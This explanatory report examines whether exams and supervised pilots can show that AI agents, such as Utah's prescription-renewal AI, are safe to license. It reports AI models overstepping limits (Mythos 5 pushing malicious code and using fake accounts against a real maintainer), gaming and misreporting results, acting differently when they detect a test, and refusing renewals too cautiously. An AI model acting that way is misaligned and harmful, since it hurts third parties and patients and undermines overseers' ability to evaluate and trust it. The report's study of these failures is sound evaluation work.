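In script concordance tests, test-takers judge how a new fact should change a decision. The tests were designed for cases where experts disagree. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* collected 750 such questions from ten sources and compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 54 and 59 percent. The models often matched the students but not the senior residents or experienced doctors.

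A later version of the study tested ten models, and the best scored 67.8 percent. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90 percent of the time. Education News Canada (2025) reports that some changes meant to improve the models' reasoning made them more overconfident. This fits the first results, in which the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o.

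The scoring may exaggerate the gap because it favors candidates who avoid the ends of the scale. A model that chooses the ends will lose marks even when its answers are in the right direction. But scoring alone would not explain why a model treats an irrelevant fact as relevant. The models of late 2026 may not have the same weakness, since the published results cover only models from 2025 and earlier.

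Law has a similar gap between knowledge and its use. Karp and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models could search a library of legal texts. They did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but all three failed the written part, which asks for a judgment in a realistic case. They cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly. An AI marker's grades also often differed from the official examiners' grades, which is a reason for exam boards to be cautious about using AI to cut the cost of marking long answers.

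An April 2026 study of 21 models found the same pattern in medicine. The models worked through 29 standardized cases step by step, Medical Economics reports, and named the right final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time once they had all the information. Earlier in the case, they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80 percent of the time. The renewal agent would usually be at that earlier stage. When the patient says she feels light-headed, nobody has examined her yet, and the agent has to consider both the heat and a bleed as possible causes.

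### Models that outperform doctors

In other studies, models did better than doctors when information was scarce. A paper in *Science*, summarized in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), tested OpenAI's o1 on published puzzles and on real cases from an emergency department. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, o1 made the right diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 55 percent for two experienced physicians. According to NEJM Journal Watch, Google's AMIE system listed the correct diagnosis more often than unaided doctors in a set of more than 300 difficult published cases, although it saw only the patient's history and the doctors also saw test results.

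These results are hard to explain by the exploitation of answer options, because there were none. They also suggest that the 80 percent failure rate in the April study depends heavily on what counts as an appropriate list, since a list can include the right diagnosis but omit a dangerous alternative.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd makes two useful criticisms of the *Science* paper. Five of its six experiments compare o1 with doctors from earlier publications, who had different graders and sometimes different cases. In the emergency department, the gap between o1 and the physicians was no longer statistically significant by the time the patients were admitted. The first criticism does not apply to the emergency cases, which are the best evidence in the models' favor, because o1 and the physicians assessed the same patients.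 But o1 worked from records that hospital staff had written, and did not have to take a history from the patient or decide whether to act on it.

In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a randomized study of 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read about a medical problem, then said what might be causing it and what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

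When given the medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. They often left out details the model needed or did not follow its correct suggestions. The models' results on exam-style questions and with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

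The models in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The renewal agent also acts on its own decisions, so its results would not suffer from users ignoring its advice. But it would still depend on what patients tell it. A licensing exam that supplied a complete account of the light-headed patient would not test whether the agent could get that information from the patient, which is the step where many of the Oxford conversations went wrong.

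### What do benchmark scores measure?

Medical exams are one kind of benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many papers set out to measure something with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness.

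There is also little published evidence that human licensing exams are valid, so a board could not solve the problem by borrowing one.

Still, benchmark scores carry some information. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, and statisticians can summarize this pattern as a general factor, as psychologists do with human intelligence. Scores would not correlate this way if they were mostly noise or reflected tricks that worked on only one test.

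Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The usual factor analysis ignores size, while methods that predict scores from size ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two by assuming that size affects a model's capabilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some error. On results from a large public leaderboard, this approach fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than the size-based method.

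Size does make models more capable, so a general factor that tracks size still helps distinguish weak models from strong ones. It is less useful to a licensing board, because two renewal agents may run on models of similar size, or even on the same model, and differ only in their instructions and the records they can open. A general factor would hardly distinguish them, although one might be far safer than the other.

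A board could instead test the link in AI by giving its exam to many agents and comparing their scores with the quality of their work, but finding enough agents would be hard. The studies of doctors covered thousands of people. If a board tested 20 agents and found a correlation of 0.5, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. The range would be wider if several agents shared an underlying model, and even separate models are not fully independent. In the genetics study, models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

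## Does an AI that answers well also act well?

An exam question about the light-headed patient tests whether an agent knows what to do. In the clinic, the agent also has to do it, perhaps over two days of waiting for a reply and a blood test, with no examiner watching. Knowledge, skill and diligence don't always go together in people. A medical student may know which operation a patient needs but be unable to perform it, and a skilled surgeon may cut corners late on a Friday.

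The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. It considers testing for misbehavior "a significantly harder scientific problem". In July 2026, one of the institute's own tests went wrong in a way that showed how different the two can be.

### Right answers and a real attack

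The institute was measuring how well AI models could hack. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the task and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

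Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior.

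Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the institute with a simulated internet. AI agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

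With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack (which included preparing one) in all 25 runs, even with all 16 facts added. By the rule of three, the true rate under those conditions is probably at least 88 percent. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 runs. This model would usually have answered correctly on a licensing exam that laid out the facts and asked what was right.

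Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the seven models gave answers that clearly did not match their actions.

Part of the explanation seems to be what Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that the models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many programmers use. In 12 percent of its answers, it treated the date as suspicious because the year was 2026, which was correct. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever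 conclusion let it finish its task, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

The length of the task seems to matter too. The model's original summary had already described real people as "personas", and as its work went on, the model became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated. A renewal agent could go wrong in the same way without malice. On Monday it might note that the patient's light-headedness is probably due to the heat, and by Wednesday its summary might leave out the "probably". An exam that presents the case once, with all the facts in the question, would not detect this.

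All of these experiments concern hacking exercises, and being told to break into a network is already an unusual situation for a model. Nobody has shown that a prescribing agent would find excuses to renew a drug. Still, the incidents led Anthropic to raise its general estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the next Mythos model.

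### Why a clean record can mislead

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to learn why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical obstacles |
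| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, so a board that looked only at the score would license both. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack seemed unlikely to work, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier or if its developer made it more capable. The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate, and the researchers call them indicative only. Still, they are a good argument for grading how an agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself.

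### Knowing the subject and doing the job

A model can also know a great deal, be entirely willing, and still do the job badly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, saw signs of this in Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

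Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a biology exercise in which the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Most of the participants said they could not have finished the exercise in time without it, so a model can evidently be very useful despite weak judgment.

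These examples come from research, which is much harder than renewing lisinopril. Checking a blood test is closer to the verifiable tasks that models do well. But to handle the remark about light-headedness, the agent has to decide which of several facts matters most, and models are weaker at that.

### Recognizing the exam

Even an agent with the necessary knowledge and skill may behave differently once the exam is over. AI researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognizes that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This has become common in the newest models, although published figures measure different things.

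In the simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of its conduct, in only 2 percent of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Later Claude models raised the possibility much more often.

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in both Mythos 5.2's internal activity and its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

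In its reasoning, Meta's Muse Spark named two of the organizations that test AI models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. This awareness of being tested seems hard to train away. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which awareness rose even though researchers had removed every example that showed it.

An AI that realizes it is being tested can spoil even a test of knowledge or skill. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A board could prevent that with secret questions and a locked-down exam room, but it is much harder to prevent an agent from behaving better than usual because it knows it is being tested.

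If a candidate behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, that is a bigger problem for a licence than for most other uses of a test, because a licence covers conduct after the exam. A candidate can't fake knowing which drugs harm a fetus, so a good score on such questions is real evidence of knowledge whether or not the candidate knows it is an exam. But a candidate can act carefully during the exam and less carefully afterwards, so a pass is evidence of conduct only under examination. Human candidates do this too, and most drivers probably check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car.

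A little algebra shows how much this could matter:

exam error rate = a × e₁ + (1 − a) × e₂

clinic error rate = c × e₁ + (1 − c) × e₂

Here a is the share of exam cases that the agent treats as tests, c is the share of real cases that it treats as tests, e₁ is its error rate on cases it treats as tests, and e₂ is its error rate on all other cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 cases it treats as tests and one in every 100 other cases. It treats 95 percent of exam cases and 1 percent of real cases as tests. Its error rate is then about one in 1,700 in the exam and one in 100 in the clinic.

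### Does awareness change behavior?

If e₁ and e₂ are equal, the exam and the clinic give the same result however often the agent recognizes a test. cheema calls this evaluation invariance. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic accepts that Claude may notice a test but asks it to act the same way regardless. Results so far vary on whether models do this.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempted models to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53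 percent with it.

This was one task, and the author calls the work very tentative, but other observations in the same post support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of a set of purpose-built traps, yet it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task. It also misreported some of its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. An agent like this would do well on an exam made of obvious ethical traps, and the board would learn little about its ordinary work.

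*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* has stronger evidence of cause and effect, because its researchers changed the models' awareness of being tested. In several open models, they found the pattern of internal activity that goes with recognizing a test, then strengthened or weakened it. This significantly changed how the models responded to harmful requests, but the effect differed between models. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, which covers 32,000 runs of six models, found that a prompt's wording predicted changes in refusals better than anything the models wrote about being tested. Its results are only correlations, but they suggest that a board could not rule out an effect by searching an agent's reasoning for the word "test".

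In *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?*, a small personal study, Claude Opus 4.7's answers were much the same whether or not the prompt mentioned an evaluation. This does not really conflict with the result on cheating, because the study looked at how cautiously the model phrased its answers, which is a less serious matter.

How awareness of being tested changes the newest models' behavior is largely unknown, and cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The improvement between Mythos 5 and later Claude models is hard to interpret for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains it. The institute's caution seems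 right, because the models that attacked least were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their conduct. The training may have worked, but this test can't show which explanation is correct.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Regulators have faced this problem before. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Every car had passed its test with a result that was accurate for laboratory conditions.

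The comparison with Volkswagen is useful but limited, because its engineers wrote their software to cheat. Investigators could find the code, hold people responsible and order the company to remove it. When an AI model behaves better in tests, there may be no such code and no one who intended it. Training rewards good behavior in situations that resemble tests, and the model may learn to behave well mainly in those. Its behavior would probably differ by degree between tests and real use, rather than switching as Volkswagen's software did. The developer may not know this is happening. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A rule against deliberate cheating would therefore not be enough.

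Unlike Volkswagen's cars, Mythos 5 behaved *worse* in the July incident because it treated real people as part of an exercise. A test may therefore make a model look too safe if the model treats it as a check on its conduct, or too dangerous if the model treats the people in it as unreal. In a clinic, mistaking real patients for simulated ones is the more alarming error. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported signs of a belief in being simulated in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. Nobody has measured the rate for a renewal agent, but at 0.76 percent it would show signs of doubting that the patient was real in 7,600 of every million renewals.

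### Tests the agent does not notice

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in Volkswagen's emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. A board could do the equivalent for a renewal agent by slipping messages from invented patients into the clinic's normal queue without warning, as some health researchers send actors to doctors' offices.

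In terms of the algebra, this brings a closer to c. It works only if the agent cannot tell the invented patients from the real ones, and a whole medical record is harder to fake than a message. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Igor Ivanov reports making misbehavior tests that could not be distinguished from real use, but this is a developer's account of his own method. He also argues that it would be fine for models to always suspect a test, because they would then behave the same everywhere. This argument holds if the agent suspects that an examiner is watching, but not if it doubts that the patient exists.

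The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests realistic, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested. It argues that conclusions from evaluations are unsound without such measures.

A board could also compare an agent's exam with records of its real work. If it handed over 98 percent of the worrying messages in the exam but 80 percent in the clinic, the exam was not a fair sample of its conduct. This comparison depends on finding the cases that went wrong, which is difficult. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a fourth. Anthropic then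 scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This shows that developers can search records on a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that they would find subtle errors. A break-in leaves web addresses in the record, while a renewal issued when the agent should have asked the patient a question looks like any other renewal.

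The most ambitious approach is to look inside the model, which can reveal awareness of being tested that the model never puts into words. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that recognized tests and changed its behavior without any trace of this in its reasoning. Researchers can also weaken the internal signal and see whether the agent behaves worse, which would give a direct estimate of the difference between e₁ and e₂. The work on open models shows that this is possible in principle. But a licensing board would have to demand access to the model's internals from the developer, and nobody can yet be sure of having found every signal. When METR reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6, it rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because models can recognize artificial traps.

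### When could people defer to an agent?

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, asked a more demanding version of the question in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025): when could developers hand AI safety research itself to AI agents? He required that the agents be at least as capable as the human experts they replace, and that developers have good reason to expect the agents to remain trustworthy until the work is finished.

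An exam could do a lot to show that an agent meets the capability condition, especially if it included open-ended tasks like METR's. It could do much less for the trust condition, because an announced test can't show how an agent behaves when it sees no sign of one. Clymer's case is also harder than licensing an agent to renew prescriptions, because human researchers may be unable to tell whether a new idea in AI safety is sound, whereas a doctor can check any renewal. A board can therefore have doctors check a random sample of renewals without settling whether the agent is trustworthy in general. If the sample is chosen after the agent has acted, nothing in the patient's message or record can reveal which renewals will be checked.

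## What can supervised work add to an exam?

A renewal agent that has only passed an exam has never handled a real patient's request. A board could introduce it to that work in stages: simulation, a trial alongside human staff in which its decisions aren't used, review before each decision takes effect, review afterwards, and finally work within a narrow scope while the board tracks what happens to patients. Each stage provides evidence that the earlier ones could not.

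### Five stages

In *simulation*, the agent works through whole cases with invented patients. Unlike most exam questions, a simulated case can continue after the agent's first reply. The patient on lisinopril might ignore the question about black stools for a day, and the examiners would see whether the agent reminds her, alerts a doctor or forgets. But the examiners decide what the patients say, so the simulation won't include any kind of message they didn't think of. The agent may also realize that it is being tested.

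*Silent running* fixes the first of these problems. The agent reads the clinic's real messages and records what it would do, while the staff handle the requests as usual. Worrying symptoms now appear as often as they do in real life, in the middle of messages about something else. But the agent cannot affect the conversation. If it would have asked a patient whether she had fainted, and the nurse didn't ask, nobody learns how the patient would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

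With *review before release* (level A2), the agent talks to patients itself, and a doctor must approve each order before it goes to the pharmacy. This tests whether the agent can get the facts it needs from real people, but a doctor's approval is weaker evidence than it seems. The doctor may see only what the agent gathered, so a case can look routine because the agent never asked about bleeding. After 200 sound renewals in a row, the doctor may also approve the next one out of habit. A board could measure this by slipping bad renewals into the queue and blocking any that the doctor approves. If reviewers stop only half of them, they are probably missing many real errors too, and the agent's true error rate could be about twice the rate they find.

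With *review afterwards* (level A3), the agent sends the order itself and a doctor checks it later. This shows how the agent behaves when nobody will catch a mistake before the order goes out. The timing of the review matters because a doctor who finds a bad renewal the same day can phone the patient, but a month later the patient may have already taken the full 30-day supply.

In the last stage, the agent works alone within a narrow scope and the board tracks outcomes such as falls, hospital admissions and deaths. Reviewers can all be wrong about a renewal, and supervisors' ratings of trainee doctors did not predict how many of the trainees' patients would die. Outcomes are the only direct evidence of harm, but they are rare, arrive late and have many causes. The board would also need to compare the agent's patients with similar patients whose prescriptions were renewed by people.

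### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah has written several of these stages into a contract. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend state rules for one company while the office gathers evidence. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let its AI renew prescriptions. The service started in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

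The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed without changing the title, sets the terms. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

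The list of about 190 drugs includes lisinopril and excludes controlled substances and injectables. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with the inclusion of metformin, for which kidney tests are relevant according to the same memorandum, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally set by blood tests.

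Utah did not require an exam. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks for "any evidence the product will work as intended" and gives testing before deployment as one example. Companies also provide a demonstration version that officials can try to break, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

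Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, with both of its co-founders among the authors. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. These results are good, but diagnosing a new sore throat is a different job from renewing a prescription, where the danger is that a drug that has worked for years has started to do harm.

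The agreement then set three phases of review. A second Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, has a similar structure.

| Review by a doctor | Doctronic renewals, original terms | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
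| A sample, after release | 5 to 10 percent, reviewed monthly | A sample, reviewed weekly |

By the rule of three, if 250 renewals produced no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. A clean record over all 1,250 patients, with one renewal each, would lower that limit to 0.24 percent, which still allows up to 2,400 dangerous errors per million renewals. The third phase would find rare errors slowly. Suppose the service handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes one dangerous error in every 1,000. The monthly sample would include, on average, only 0.5 to 1 of that month's ten dangerous errors.

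The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions and the office's approval before moving to the second phase. This prevents a good record on allergy tablets from counting as evidence about blood thinners. But the agreement doesn't give the figures Doctronic must reach on the measures it names, such as how often doctors agree with the AI.

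### What the reviewers found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results that Doctronic published in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and reviewers considered 31 percent of those refusals too cautious.

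For every 1,000 requests, there would have been 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would have questioned about 65 of these, and about 22 would have had neither doctor's approval. About 87 other patients would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97 percent figure is biased upward because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second. The second opinion could therefore only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor would probably have disputed some of the approved renewals too. The sample was also small, and both doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the case on information the AI had gathered.

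The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. Matching the reviewers' rate of agreement is a fair standard for cases where doctors legitimately differ, but it is less reassuring if two hurried doctors agree because both overlook the same symptom. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, which could address this problem if its reviewers also contact some of the patients.

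About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to an earlier update on the state's page about the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

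### The call to suspend it

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and they feared that the AI would authorize renewals without enough clinical oversight.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They promised to begin the second phase only after the first had shown consistent safety, and invited the board to review the data. They also said that such a letter should have come out of a public meeting.

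The reply addressed the risk to patients in April, when the AI was at level A2, but not the board's larger worry about what would happen when the doctors stepped back. Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call in May. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. At the board's meeting that month, one member remarked that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it, according to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

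The dispute changed the pilot. The board set up a working group that now reviews proposals with the AI office. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list. In its May memorandum, the office also proposed that the AI ask every patient on certain blood thinners about bruising, black stools and other signs of bleeding before each renewal. The AI would send anyone who answers yes to a doctor.

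A rule like that is probably safer than relying on the agent's judgment. But the more such rules a pilot has, the less its results can show about the agent's judgment. A good record would support licensing this system with these rules, but it would be weak evidence of how the same model would do without them.

About seven months into the pilot, a doctor was still approving every renewal. The pilot's original term ran to October 2026. According to the state's FAQ, the pilot would continue only if the office decided it should, and in late October the FAQ did not record a continuation.

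### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot goes further, because its AI chooses a treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams and other skin treatments for adults with non-severe acne. The AI chooses from approved treatment plans using photographs and structured questions. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

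A doctor approves every prescription only for the first 100 patients. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, up to 20 of the next 500 patients could receive a prescription that a doctor would have questioned. This seems tolerable for acne cream, especially with daily review, because the cream rarely does lasting harm, but the same rate would be alarming for a blood thinner.

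Utah's permission may not be legally sufficient. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the same article, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

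### Why cars are easier to judge

Driverless cars have a much longer record of working alone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. They had 91 percent fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag, with an interval of 76 to 98 percent. None of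 the 11 types of crash was significantly more common among Waymo's cars than among human drivers.

The researchers have a stake in the result, but they took Waymo's crashes from reports that federal regulators require, so outsiders can check the data. The study is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 fatal injuries over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. The study also can't directly show whether Waymo meets the British standard, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Comparing an AI with the Cicero Institute's "reasonably prudent" provider is difficult for the same reason.

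Still, this is far better evidence than any medical board has about an AI agent. A crash usually happens within seconds of the mistake. The car's sensors record it, somebody reports it, and the mileage shows how many chances there were to crash. If the renewal agent overlooks a patient's light-headedness, she may fall in her kitchen three weeks later, and the hospital may never learn who renewed her tablets. Bad legal advice can stay hidden even longer.

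A board could narrow this gap by choosing outcomes that appear sooner. The agent could message every patient after two weeks to ask about dizziness, falls and hospital visits, and staff could phone those who don't reply, since some of them may be in hospital. The clinic could also send a random share of eligible requests to doctors instead of the AI, to allow a fair comparison. The Utah office acknowledges that without one, nobody knows how patients who choose an AI differ from those who don't.

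### When the agent changes

Waymo updates its software regularly, so more than one version drove those 56.7 million miles. A renewal agent can change too, because its behavior depends on the underlying model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the records it can see. If any of these changes, the earlier evidence may no longer apply to the current agent.

Doctronic's results show how easily this could happen. After reviewers called 31 percent of the refusals overly cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Some patients would get their drugs sooner, but caution also protects the light-headed patient, and a version that hands over fewer harmless cases may also hand over fewer dangerous ones. The 91 percent agreement rate came from the more cautious version. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, which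 also lets clinical outcomes feed back into the AI's training but doesn't name any change that would return the system to an earlier phase.

Repeating every stage after every change would be impractical, and it would delay urgent repairs. A board could match the test to the change:

- A new underlying model, or retraining of the old one, would mean a new exam, a period of silent running and another round of review before release.
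- New instructions about when to renew or hand over would mean replaying past cases before the change goes live.
- A new tool or source of records would mean a period of review before release, because the agent may misread what it finds there.
- A new group of drugs or patients would start at the first phase, as drug groups now do in Utah.
- An unexplained shift in how often the agent renews or hands over would trigger an investigation even if the developer had changed nothing, since the patients or the medical guidance may have changed.

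Replaying old cases to compare a new version of an agent with the old one takes little of doctors' time. If a clinic keeps 10,000 old requests and the two versions decide 200 of them differently, doctors need to read only those 200 to see whether the new version is better or worse. But a replay will miss errors that both versions make, and a saved conversation cannot continue if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't.

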